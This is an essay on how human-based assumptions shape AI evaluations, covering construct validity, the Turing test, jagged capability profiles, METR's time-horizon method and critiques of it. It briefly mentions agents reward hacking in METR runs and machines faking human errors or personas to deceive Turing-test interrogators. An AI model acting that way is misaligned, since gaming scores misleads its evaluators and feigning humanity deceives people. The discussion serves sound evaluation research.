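# Human-Anchored Assumptions in the Design of AI Evaluations

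## What does it mean to test an AI as if it were a person?

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system a task, applies a scoring rule to the result, and treats the score as evidence of what the system can do. AI companies run evaluations before they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress from one model to the next. Most of the systems tested are language models, which read and write text in tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one). Many now work as agents, running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and can take many steps towards a goal.

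Much of the material in AI tests comes from tests for people. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Test designers also borrow less visible features, such as time limits, difficulty ratings and pass marks. This is often sensible, since the exams already exist and readers know roughly what a good mark on them means. But a borrowed feature rests on a premise about the test-taker, such as that it works at a human pace or that it tires, which nobody had to state while every test-taker was human. A human-anchored assumption is a premise of this kind in a test's design or scoring. It is justified only if the test-taker resembles a person in the relevant respect.

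### From a score to a claim about ability

A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and a success criterion, and a run is one complete attempt at it by an AI system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and recommends several per task, because the same agent can pass one run and fail the next. Each run has a budget, a limit the tester sets on clock time, tokens, steps or money. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then scores the run by examining the end state or the whole record of what the agent did. The record can conflict with the end state, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the airline's database holds no reservation.

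Suppose an agent passes 64 tasks out of 100. Strictly, the 64% describes one model with one set of tools, under one budget, as scored by one grader. Saying that the model "can reason" or "can do a junior engineer's work" is a further inference. Bean and colleagues break that inference into a chain that runs from a phenomenon of interest to a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and finally a claim about the phenomenon. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct answer.

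Any step in the inference from a test score to an ability can fail. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's written policy. The model found a loophole in the policy and reached a better result for the customer than the one the test's designers had intended, so the grader marked it as a failure. The score was accurate by the rules of the test, but it would have been wrong to take it as a sign of inability.

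Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its designers want to measure. The notion comes from psychological testing, where the quality in question (personality, say) is never open to direct inspection. Validity also depends on who sits the test, which is easy to forget. Bean and colleagues give a simple case. The AIME is an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. With human entrants this does no harm. A teenager who can find the trick in an AIME problem can also multiply two ugly six-digit numbers, given paper and some patience, and nobody needs to check. With language models somebody does need to check, because these models have struggled with larger numbers, and success on the AIME's friendly ones does not predict success on the rest. The exam paper is the same in both cases.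 What has gone missing is a background fact about people that made the wider conclusion safe. (Give the model a calculator and this particular gap may well close, but then the tester has to know that the gap was there.)

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human exams and personality tests are instruments that psychologists calibrate on a particular population. They compare giving these tests to an AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well return a number, but if the number is zero, nobody concludes that the robot has died. Calibration has limits even among humans, which is why nobody gives the SAT, a test for older adolescents applying to American colleges, to small children.

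Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, have a formal version of this requirement. In the simplest model, a test-taker's score on item $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the hidden trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the item reflects that trait, $\alpha_i$ is a constant for the item and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. A test has measurement invariance for a group $g$ if

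$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ of the trait, $F$ being the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they come from. An AIME problem with easy numbers might be a good sign of general arithmetic skill in people (a high $\lambda_i$) and a poor one in language models. If so, equal marks do not mean equal skill.

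Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and build tests for AI systems instead. This seems to go further than their argument requires. If invariance fails, researchers can't treat a model's exam mark as a measure of the human trait. They can still claim that the model can answer this sort of exam question, which is sometimes all a user wants to know. Problems start when people interpret this narrower claim as a claim about the trait.

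### Turing's imitation game

The first human-anchored test of a machine is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a party game as a less vague replacement for the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions one machine and one human and must identify the human.

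Turing's test uses typed messages so that test-takers aren't penalised for irrelevant physical traits. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But a machine's speed and accuracy could still reveal that it was a machine. In his specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, but he later considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

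A machine that adds too quickly and correctly to pass as human fails Turing's test. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) recounts how builders of early chatbots applied this lesson. The program Julia typed with artificial delays and left in some errors. In 1995 a contestant for the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's test, slowed his program's typing so much that a judge had time for only one or two questions.

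Turing himself raised the obvious objection that machines might do something that deserves the name of thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would infer that he cannot think. Turing called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play the game well. This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the test one-sided, because although passing the test is some evidence of thinking, failing it shows very little.

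Passing the test may also mean less than Turing hoped. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute games in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, so they were right in only 27% of games. The model had been prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. Without that prompt, the same model was taken for the human 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a report on the published study. Bergen thinks the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

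In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) connect current AI evaluation to Turing's imitation game. Few evaluators now ask a model to pass for human, but many still assume that its capabilities should be measured the way a person's would be. Ibrahim and Cheng argue for using both human-based tests and tests that don't treat the model like a person, because human-based tests can show where human and machine abilities overlap but miss failures peculiar to machines.

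### Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (*Computational Linguistics*), distinguish two opposite errors. Anthropomorphic bias, the better known, is crediting a language model with human qualities without justification. Anthropocentric bias is holding the model to human standards without justifying them, and refusing to accept that real competence might look quite unlike our own.

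Millière and Rathkopf's argument rests on a distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. Performance is how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who panics can perform badly despite knowing the material. Psychologists who study people consider both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models almost always apply the distinction in one direction. They suspect that a good score hides a lack of ability, but accept a bad score as evidence that the ability is missing. Their motive is respectable, since they want to resist hype, but the asymmetry still needs to be justified.

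One form of the bias is auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that failure on a test of some competence always shows that the competence is absent, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, a tester can check subject-verb agreement by asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing how probable the model rates each one. Comparing probabilities often gives the better result, because answering a question about grammar requires more than tracking grammar. The obstacle can also lie inside the model. Researchers studying small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that a network could already contain a general method for adding while memorised answers still interfered with it. Its scores on new problems stayed low until training removed the memorised answers.

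This line of thought risks letting a determined defender blame any failure on an auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf partly guard against this by requiring that an auxiliary demand actually degrade performance, which a tester can check by removing it, and that it be conceptually separate from the ability under test. The second condition leaves room for argument. For example, researchers have disagreed over whether counting positions in an alphabet is incidental to solving a letter puzzle by analogy or part of solving it.

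In the other form, mechanistic chauvinism, a model does as well as people or better, but the critic dismisses the result because the model used a different method. Millière and Rathkopf instead ask whether the method generalises. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent even if no human has ever added that way, whereas a system that looks up sums in a table of memorised answers is not, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

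An opponent can reply that human cognition is the only yardstick available, because humans are the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point. Researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but should not turn them into conditions that a machine has to satisfy. If the definition of a competence includes the physical material that implements it in people, then no silicon system can have it, whatever experiments show.

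### Jagged profiles

People who do well on one intellectual test tend to do well on others, so examiners routinely use test results to infer abilities they haven't tested. Such inferences are less reliable for language models. An AI system's abilities are called jagged when they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. In *Phrase*, O'Toole (2026) traces this use of "jagged" to a 2023 paper on the "jagged technological frontier", after which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024.

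Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put numbers on it. For each task they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Capping the result at some limit, such as 3 standard deviations in either direction, keeps one superhuman score from dominating the rest. Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the humans. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it got 41% where people averaged 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The spread of these values across tasks gives a jaggedness index, which is zero for a system that is above or below people by the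 same amount on every task. On these two tasks, the index is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model caught up on the puzzles. Two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method, and the comparison groups differ, since the mathematics figure compares the model with expert humans.

People are uneven too, and Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". A model counts as jagged only because its strengths and weaknesses depart from the usual human pattern. A system can therefore be human-level on average without being human-like. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about how an AI system's behaviour will carry over from one task to another are "dramatically off the mark", which matters to anyone interpreting test scores.

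### The assumptions in AI test design

Eight human-anchored assumptions recur in the design of AI evaluations. The right-hand column of the table lists what would have to be true of AI systems for each design choice to make sense.

| Feature of the test | Design choice | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human time as difficulty | Designers rank tasks by how long a skilled person takes, and may report an AI system's ability as a time horizon, the human time of tasks it completes with a stated probability | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems |
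| Expert ratings | Specialists judge how difficult each task is | What a specialist finds difficult, an AI system finds difficult |
| Human baselines | Designers compare an AI system's score with the measured score of a group of people | The group represents the "human level" in the claim, and both sides face the same test |
| Time limits | The tester stops a run after a period that would suit a person | An hour allows an AI system about as much work as it allows a person |
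| Single attempts | The tester scores one run per task | One try is a fair sample of what the system can achieve in use |
| Attention | Designers choose a test's length, layout and distractions with human concentration in mind | AI systems tire and lose the thread under the same conditions as people |
| Error patterns | Testers look for mistakes where people make them, and treat success on a hard item as assurance about easier ones | AI systems fail where a person would fail |
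| Human-referenced risk thresholds | Developers define a dangerous level of ability by comparison with what novices or experts can do | Matching people on the test marks the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous |

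## How does human working time become a measure of AI ability?

The best-known measure of AI progress based on human time is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Benchmark scores were rising fast but their real-world meaning was unclear, so METR aimed to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. Two hours of a programmer's work is easier to picture than a score of 64% on tasks the reader hasn't seen. The same unit can also cover both a 2019 system that completes tasks that take people a second or two and a 2026 system that completes tasks that take them days.

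In an announcement of the same title (2025), METR also argued that length matters because agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step of a task but fail when they have to string many steps together. On its tasks, the time that human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From a set of tasks to a curve

METR starts by building tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix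 reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Next, METR times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks, METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

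METR then connects each model to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its loop of actions. After tuning this setup on a small practice set, METR runs the model six independent times on every task in the main set, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which an agent scores points without doing the intended work, and correct the scores. This process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

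METR now has a human time and a success rate for every task, and fits a logistic curve to them:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the human time of a task and $p(t)$ is the predicted probability that the agent completes it. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The parameter $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles, and $\alpha$ sets the general level. At the 50% horizon the left-hand side is zero, so $\log_2 t_{50} = \alpha/\beta$. For any other probability $p$, rearranging gives

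$$t_p = t_{50} \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a $\beta$ of 0.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and $\ln 4$ is about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so METR would halve the 120 minutes 2.31 times and arrive at an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for tasks of any length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
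|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour horizon still completes almost a quarter of tasks that would take a person eight hours, and fails one in seven that would take 15 minutes.

Because the curve has only two parameters, the 50% horizon and the slope determine the 80% horizon, which can produce odd results. Suppose the agent above improves only on long tasks, so that its 50% horizon rises to three hours and the curve flattens to a $\beta$ of 0.45. Its 80% horizon then falls from 24 minutes to 21, even though the agent hasn't become worse at any task. One of the paper's main authors acknowledges this effect in a later note for METR, and would prefer a more flexible curve if there were enough tasks to fit one. The linear relationship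 between log-odds and log time is also an assumption, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it fails for tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes.

A predicted success rate of 50% does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so much of the outcome clearly depends on something other than task length.

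### Misreadings of the time horizon

The hours in an agent's time horizon measure how long the tasks take a person, as an indication of their difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work for two hours before it goes wrong. METR doesn't report how long agents take, which varies a great deal with the provider and the setup. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error. An agent can therefore finish a two-hour task in minutes, but it can also run all night and produce no more than a person could in ten minutes.

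A horizon in one field is also a poor guide to another. METR's main author notes that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. The same author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. So a statement such as "AI now has an eight-hour horizon" needs to specify the field, and an eight-hour horizon in software does not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day.

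People also treat the figures as more precise than they are. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A METR author writes of having "no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures, but a lead of 10% or 20% still means little.

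Finally, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than two hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. In the worked example, the curve reaches 98% for tasks that take a human about 80 seconds, and even this is a guess because nobody has enough data on that end of the curve. A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

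### From March 2025 to November 2026

In the first version, METR used about 170 tasks and found that horizons had doubled every six to seven months since 2019. Extending that trend, it expected AI systems to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. METR cared more about the growth rate than about any single model's horizon, and the growth rate is the more reliable result. Because the horizons range from seconds to hours, the rate would barely change if GPT-2, the 2019 model at the bottom of the range, had a horizon of three seconds instead of half a second.

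Horizons then grew faster than forecast, rising about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, or doubling every three and a half months. METR was running short of tasks too long for the newest models to complete, and in January 2026 it released version 1.1. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models.

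In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the interval was so wide. The suite contained 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs tasks on both sides of that point to locate it. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to set a tight upper limit on the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours, but by early March had raised that guess to over 100. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added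 a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

Cotra doubts that "a task of a thousand hours" means much, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of adding more long tasks. Five people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test. But a month-long software project splits up fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces that different people do in parallel. If that is generally true, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, given good enough records and other agents as managers. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring the calendar time a whole team would need, so that divisible work doesn't count as difficult just because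 there is a lot of it.

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones, and found that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, which means growth of about tenfold a year. By this time the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. (Mistakes in human times seem to matter less for the trend than for the horizons: in a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times moved by less than 10%.)

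Kinniment and colleagues also found that models showed weaker judgement where feedback is slow or unclear. When models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them, the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR called Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But there are few judgement tasks, and a verdict of "borderline" is hard to convert into hours. METR has not shown that its 3.6-month doubling time applies to this kind of work.

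### Success rates inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes.

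The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of training-run checks, which assess whether a new model's training is going as it should, but failed on 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve the code that runs a model after training (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Morris and colleagues' jaggedness therefore appears within the work of a single research staff.

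METR's formula can turn OpenAI's percentages into rough horizons. Take the middle of each band of human time on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw the line through the two success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
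| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough because a line always fits two points perfectly and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents gained a much better chance of completing long tasks, and the line flattened. People can therefore argue that real-world progress is fast or slow depending on which horizon they quote.

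OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, so the rise might have come partly from researchers making better choices about what to delegate, as well as from better models. If an agent succeeds on 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, and 30% of the tasks it receives are of the easier kind, its overall success rate is 41%. If its users notice what it is good at and raise that share to 50%, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agent hasn't improved. The bias can also run in the other direction, if people give a better agent harder work. An outsider can't tell which effect was larger at OpenAI.

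In September, OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026) had declared that the company now had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because that rate covers whatever researchers delegated, well-defined or not, with nobody stepping in.

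### Naam's objection to the charts

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, believes that figures like OpenAI's undermine the most influential accounts of AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons expected from METR's data with horizons computed from actual use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the expected horizon is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The original version of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research, implied horizons more than 110 times those in either company. Faisal reports that Naam's 80% horizons for real work are about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The gap has also been growing since June.

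Naam's explanation is a selection effect. A test that a program can mark needs tasks with a clear right answer, which excludes much of what makes ordinary work hard, even in computer science. Naam credits METR with working on the problem.

One reply is that the horizons on the benchmark side of the comparison are estimates rather than METR measurements. A conversion estimates a model's METR horizon from its ECI, a composite score over many benchmarks. An error in the conversion directly affects the ratio of 33, and the conversion has to cover the range where METR's own measurements had become unreliable.

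Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and he criticises the company for that. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that this index weights tasks by human working time, and that "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because this share cannot be converted into a rate of unassisted success, the reply may be right, but outsiders cannot currently test it.

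The most instructive reply concerns impossible tasks. A researcher may ask an agent for something that can't be done, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work, and the agent's failure then counts against it. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but they remain in everyday work. If 15% of the tasks given to the earlier agent, with a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, are impossible at every length, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. It does so only up to a human time of about 5 minutes. Its 80% horizon therefore drops from 24 minutes to 5, while its 50% horizon drops only from 120 minutes to 79. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, neither this agent nor a perfect one would have an 80% horizon. Naam's choice of the 80% level thus makes the comparison very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, which has nothing to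 do with the agent's ability.

The trend is also hard to interpret because the work researchers delegate may change. If they gave agents harder and vaguer work between June and October, the measured horizon would have grown slowly even if the agents improved quickly.

These replies make the factor of 33 hard to take literally, but they don't eliminate the gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam seems right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what an agent will do unaided in an office, and METR warns against this in its own notes. Naam's criticism applies mostly to people who extended METR's trend line without those warnings.

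### Why an hour of test work differs from an hour of real work

Part of the gap comes from the unit. METR's baseliners (the people it pays to attempt the tasks) start without any background, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. A fault in a large program might take its maintainer 20 minutes to fix and a stranger three hours, mostly to learn how the program works. This is a three-hour task on METR's scale, but a 20-minute task if the maintainer hands it to an agent and records how long it would have taken to do personally. The same success therefore counts towards a horizon nine times as long on METR's scale. METR acknowledges that its human times probably overestimate how long a professional needs in a normal job.

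The agent is also new to the work, and this affects its chance of success as well as the task's label. Much of what an office worker needs to know is in old conversations, unwritten habits, or colleagues' memories. A test designer who wants to be fair puts all the necessary information into the task description, but the maintainer of a program usually doesn't, and may not realise how much is missing.

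A program that marks the result also checks less than a colleague would. Code can pass every automatic test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer, for example because it lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions. METR found in follow-up work that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. The original paper had already found that agents do worse on "messier" tasks. Most jobs also involve other people, which METR's tasks do not. A METR author points out that this makes very long horizons ambiguous. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone, and no task in the suite would distinguish the two.

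Training widens the gap between benchmark and real-world performance. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can score the attempts, so any task that suits an automatic benchmark also suits this kind of training. A METR researcher concludes that designers who don't want to overestimate real-world performance face the difficult job of making tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

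Benchmark horizons can also understate what agents can do. By March 2026 agents had written a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra estimated that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on such extremely well-specified tasks, when METR's figure for the best model was about 12 hours. The tasks in METR's suite are tidier than most office work but less precisely specified than a compiler, whose correct behaviour a published standard defines in detail.

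Even a perfect measurement of an agent's time horizon on real tasks wouldn't show how much time the agent saves, because a person still has to write the prompt, wait, check the output and redo what went wrong. A METR author thinks that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to sort out. Estimating the time saved would require records of how people spend their hours while working with an agent, such as screen recordings, rather than simple counts of activity. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight hours per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. That figure measures how long the agents ran, but not how long a person would have needed for the same work or whether anyone could use the result.

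## Are tasks that people find slow or difficult also hard for AI?

One could run METR's procedure on a pocket calculator, using multiplications of longer and longer numbers as the tasks and timing people who do them with pencil and paper. To multiply an $n$-digit number by an $m$-digit number, a person has to work out about $n \times m$ single-digit products, so the human time rises steeply as the numbers get longer. The calculator answers each one in an instant, and is right whenever the answer fits on its display.

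Suppose a calculator can display 100 digits and a person needs five seconds to multiply two single digits. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers requires 2,500 of these single-digit products, which take the person about three and a half hours. The calculator gets this right because the answer has at most 100 digits. Multiplying a two-digit number by a 100-digit number requires only 200 products, which take the person about 17 minutes, but the calculator fails because the answer has at least 101 digits. A tester could fit a logistic curve to results like these and estimate a time horizon, but the estimate would depend mostly on which multiplications the tester happened to include.

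Language models are a less extreme case, since the size of the numbers does matter when they multiply without a tool. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 for products with no working shown. The model was right on every pair of numbers up to 126, then gave 10314 for 127 × 82 (the correct answer is 10414). Sato notes that an agent with a calculator might have no such limit. A task's AI difficulty, meaning how hard it is for AI systems as judged by which ones succeed, can therefore fall sharply when a tool is added, while the task is still labeled with the time a human took using pencil and paper.

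### Prediction and comparison

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, distinguish two questions about any measure that uses human-based units. The first, which they call predictiveness, is whether human time predicts AI success at all. It hardly predicts a calculator's success, for example. The second, comparability, is whether equal increases in human time correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. A ruler with unevenly spaced marks still ranks objects correctly by length, but one mark represents more length in some places than in others.

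METR's curve assumes that the marks are even, so that a doubling from 5 minutes to 10 costs an agent as much in log-odds as one from 5 hours to 10. Nguyen and Fithian took METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, up to an early Claude Mythos in May 2026, and dropped this assumption. In the simpler of their two models,

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the chance that system $j$ completes a task with human time $t$, $\alpha_j$ reflects how able the system is, and $\beta$ is the same for every system. The new part is $f$, a curve that converts human time into AI difficulty. It may bend as the data require but may never go down. If $f$ is a straight line, the formula is METR's again, with a shared slope.

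Their second model uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together, from who succeeded at what. Here each task has its own difficulty $\theta_i$:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the task's human time, $\xi_{F(i)}$ is an amount shared by all tasks in the same family (for example, variants of one exercise), and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to the task. The sizes of the last two terms show how much of the difficulty human time does not explain.

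The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI systems than one that takes three minutes.

### Why one tenfold gain is smaller than another

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the flat stretch affects a time horizon. Suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 inside the flat stretch and by 0.6 above it. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 to 30 minutes lowers the log-odds by 0.33, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours lowers them by 2.0.

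On these numbers, an agent with a 3-minute horizon completes 42% of 30-minute tasks, and only has to reach 50% to raise its horizon to 30 minutes. An agent with a 30-minute horizon completes 12% of five-hour tasks, and has to reach 50% to raise its horizon to five hours. Both gains are tenfold increases in horizon, so they look the same on METR's chart, which has a logarithmic scale.

In the flat stretch, where success falls slowly as tasks get longer, small errors in the measured success rate also become large errors in the estimated horizon. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1, an agent whose success rate rose from 50% to 52.5% on tasks of a given length would double its horizon, even if the rise were due to chance. The change in method therefore mattered most for six systems of GPT-4's generation, whose horizons METR had estimated at 2 to 15 minutes. Some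 of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

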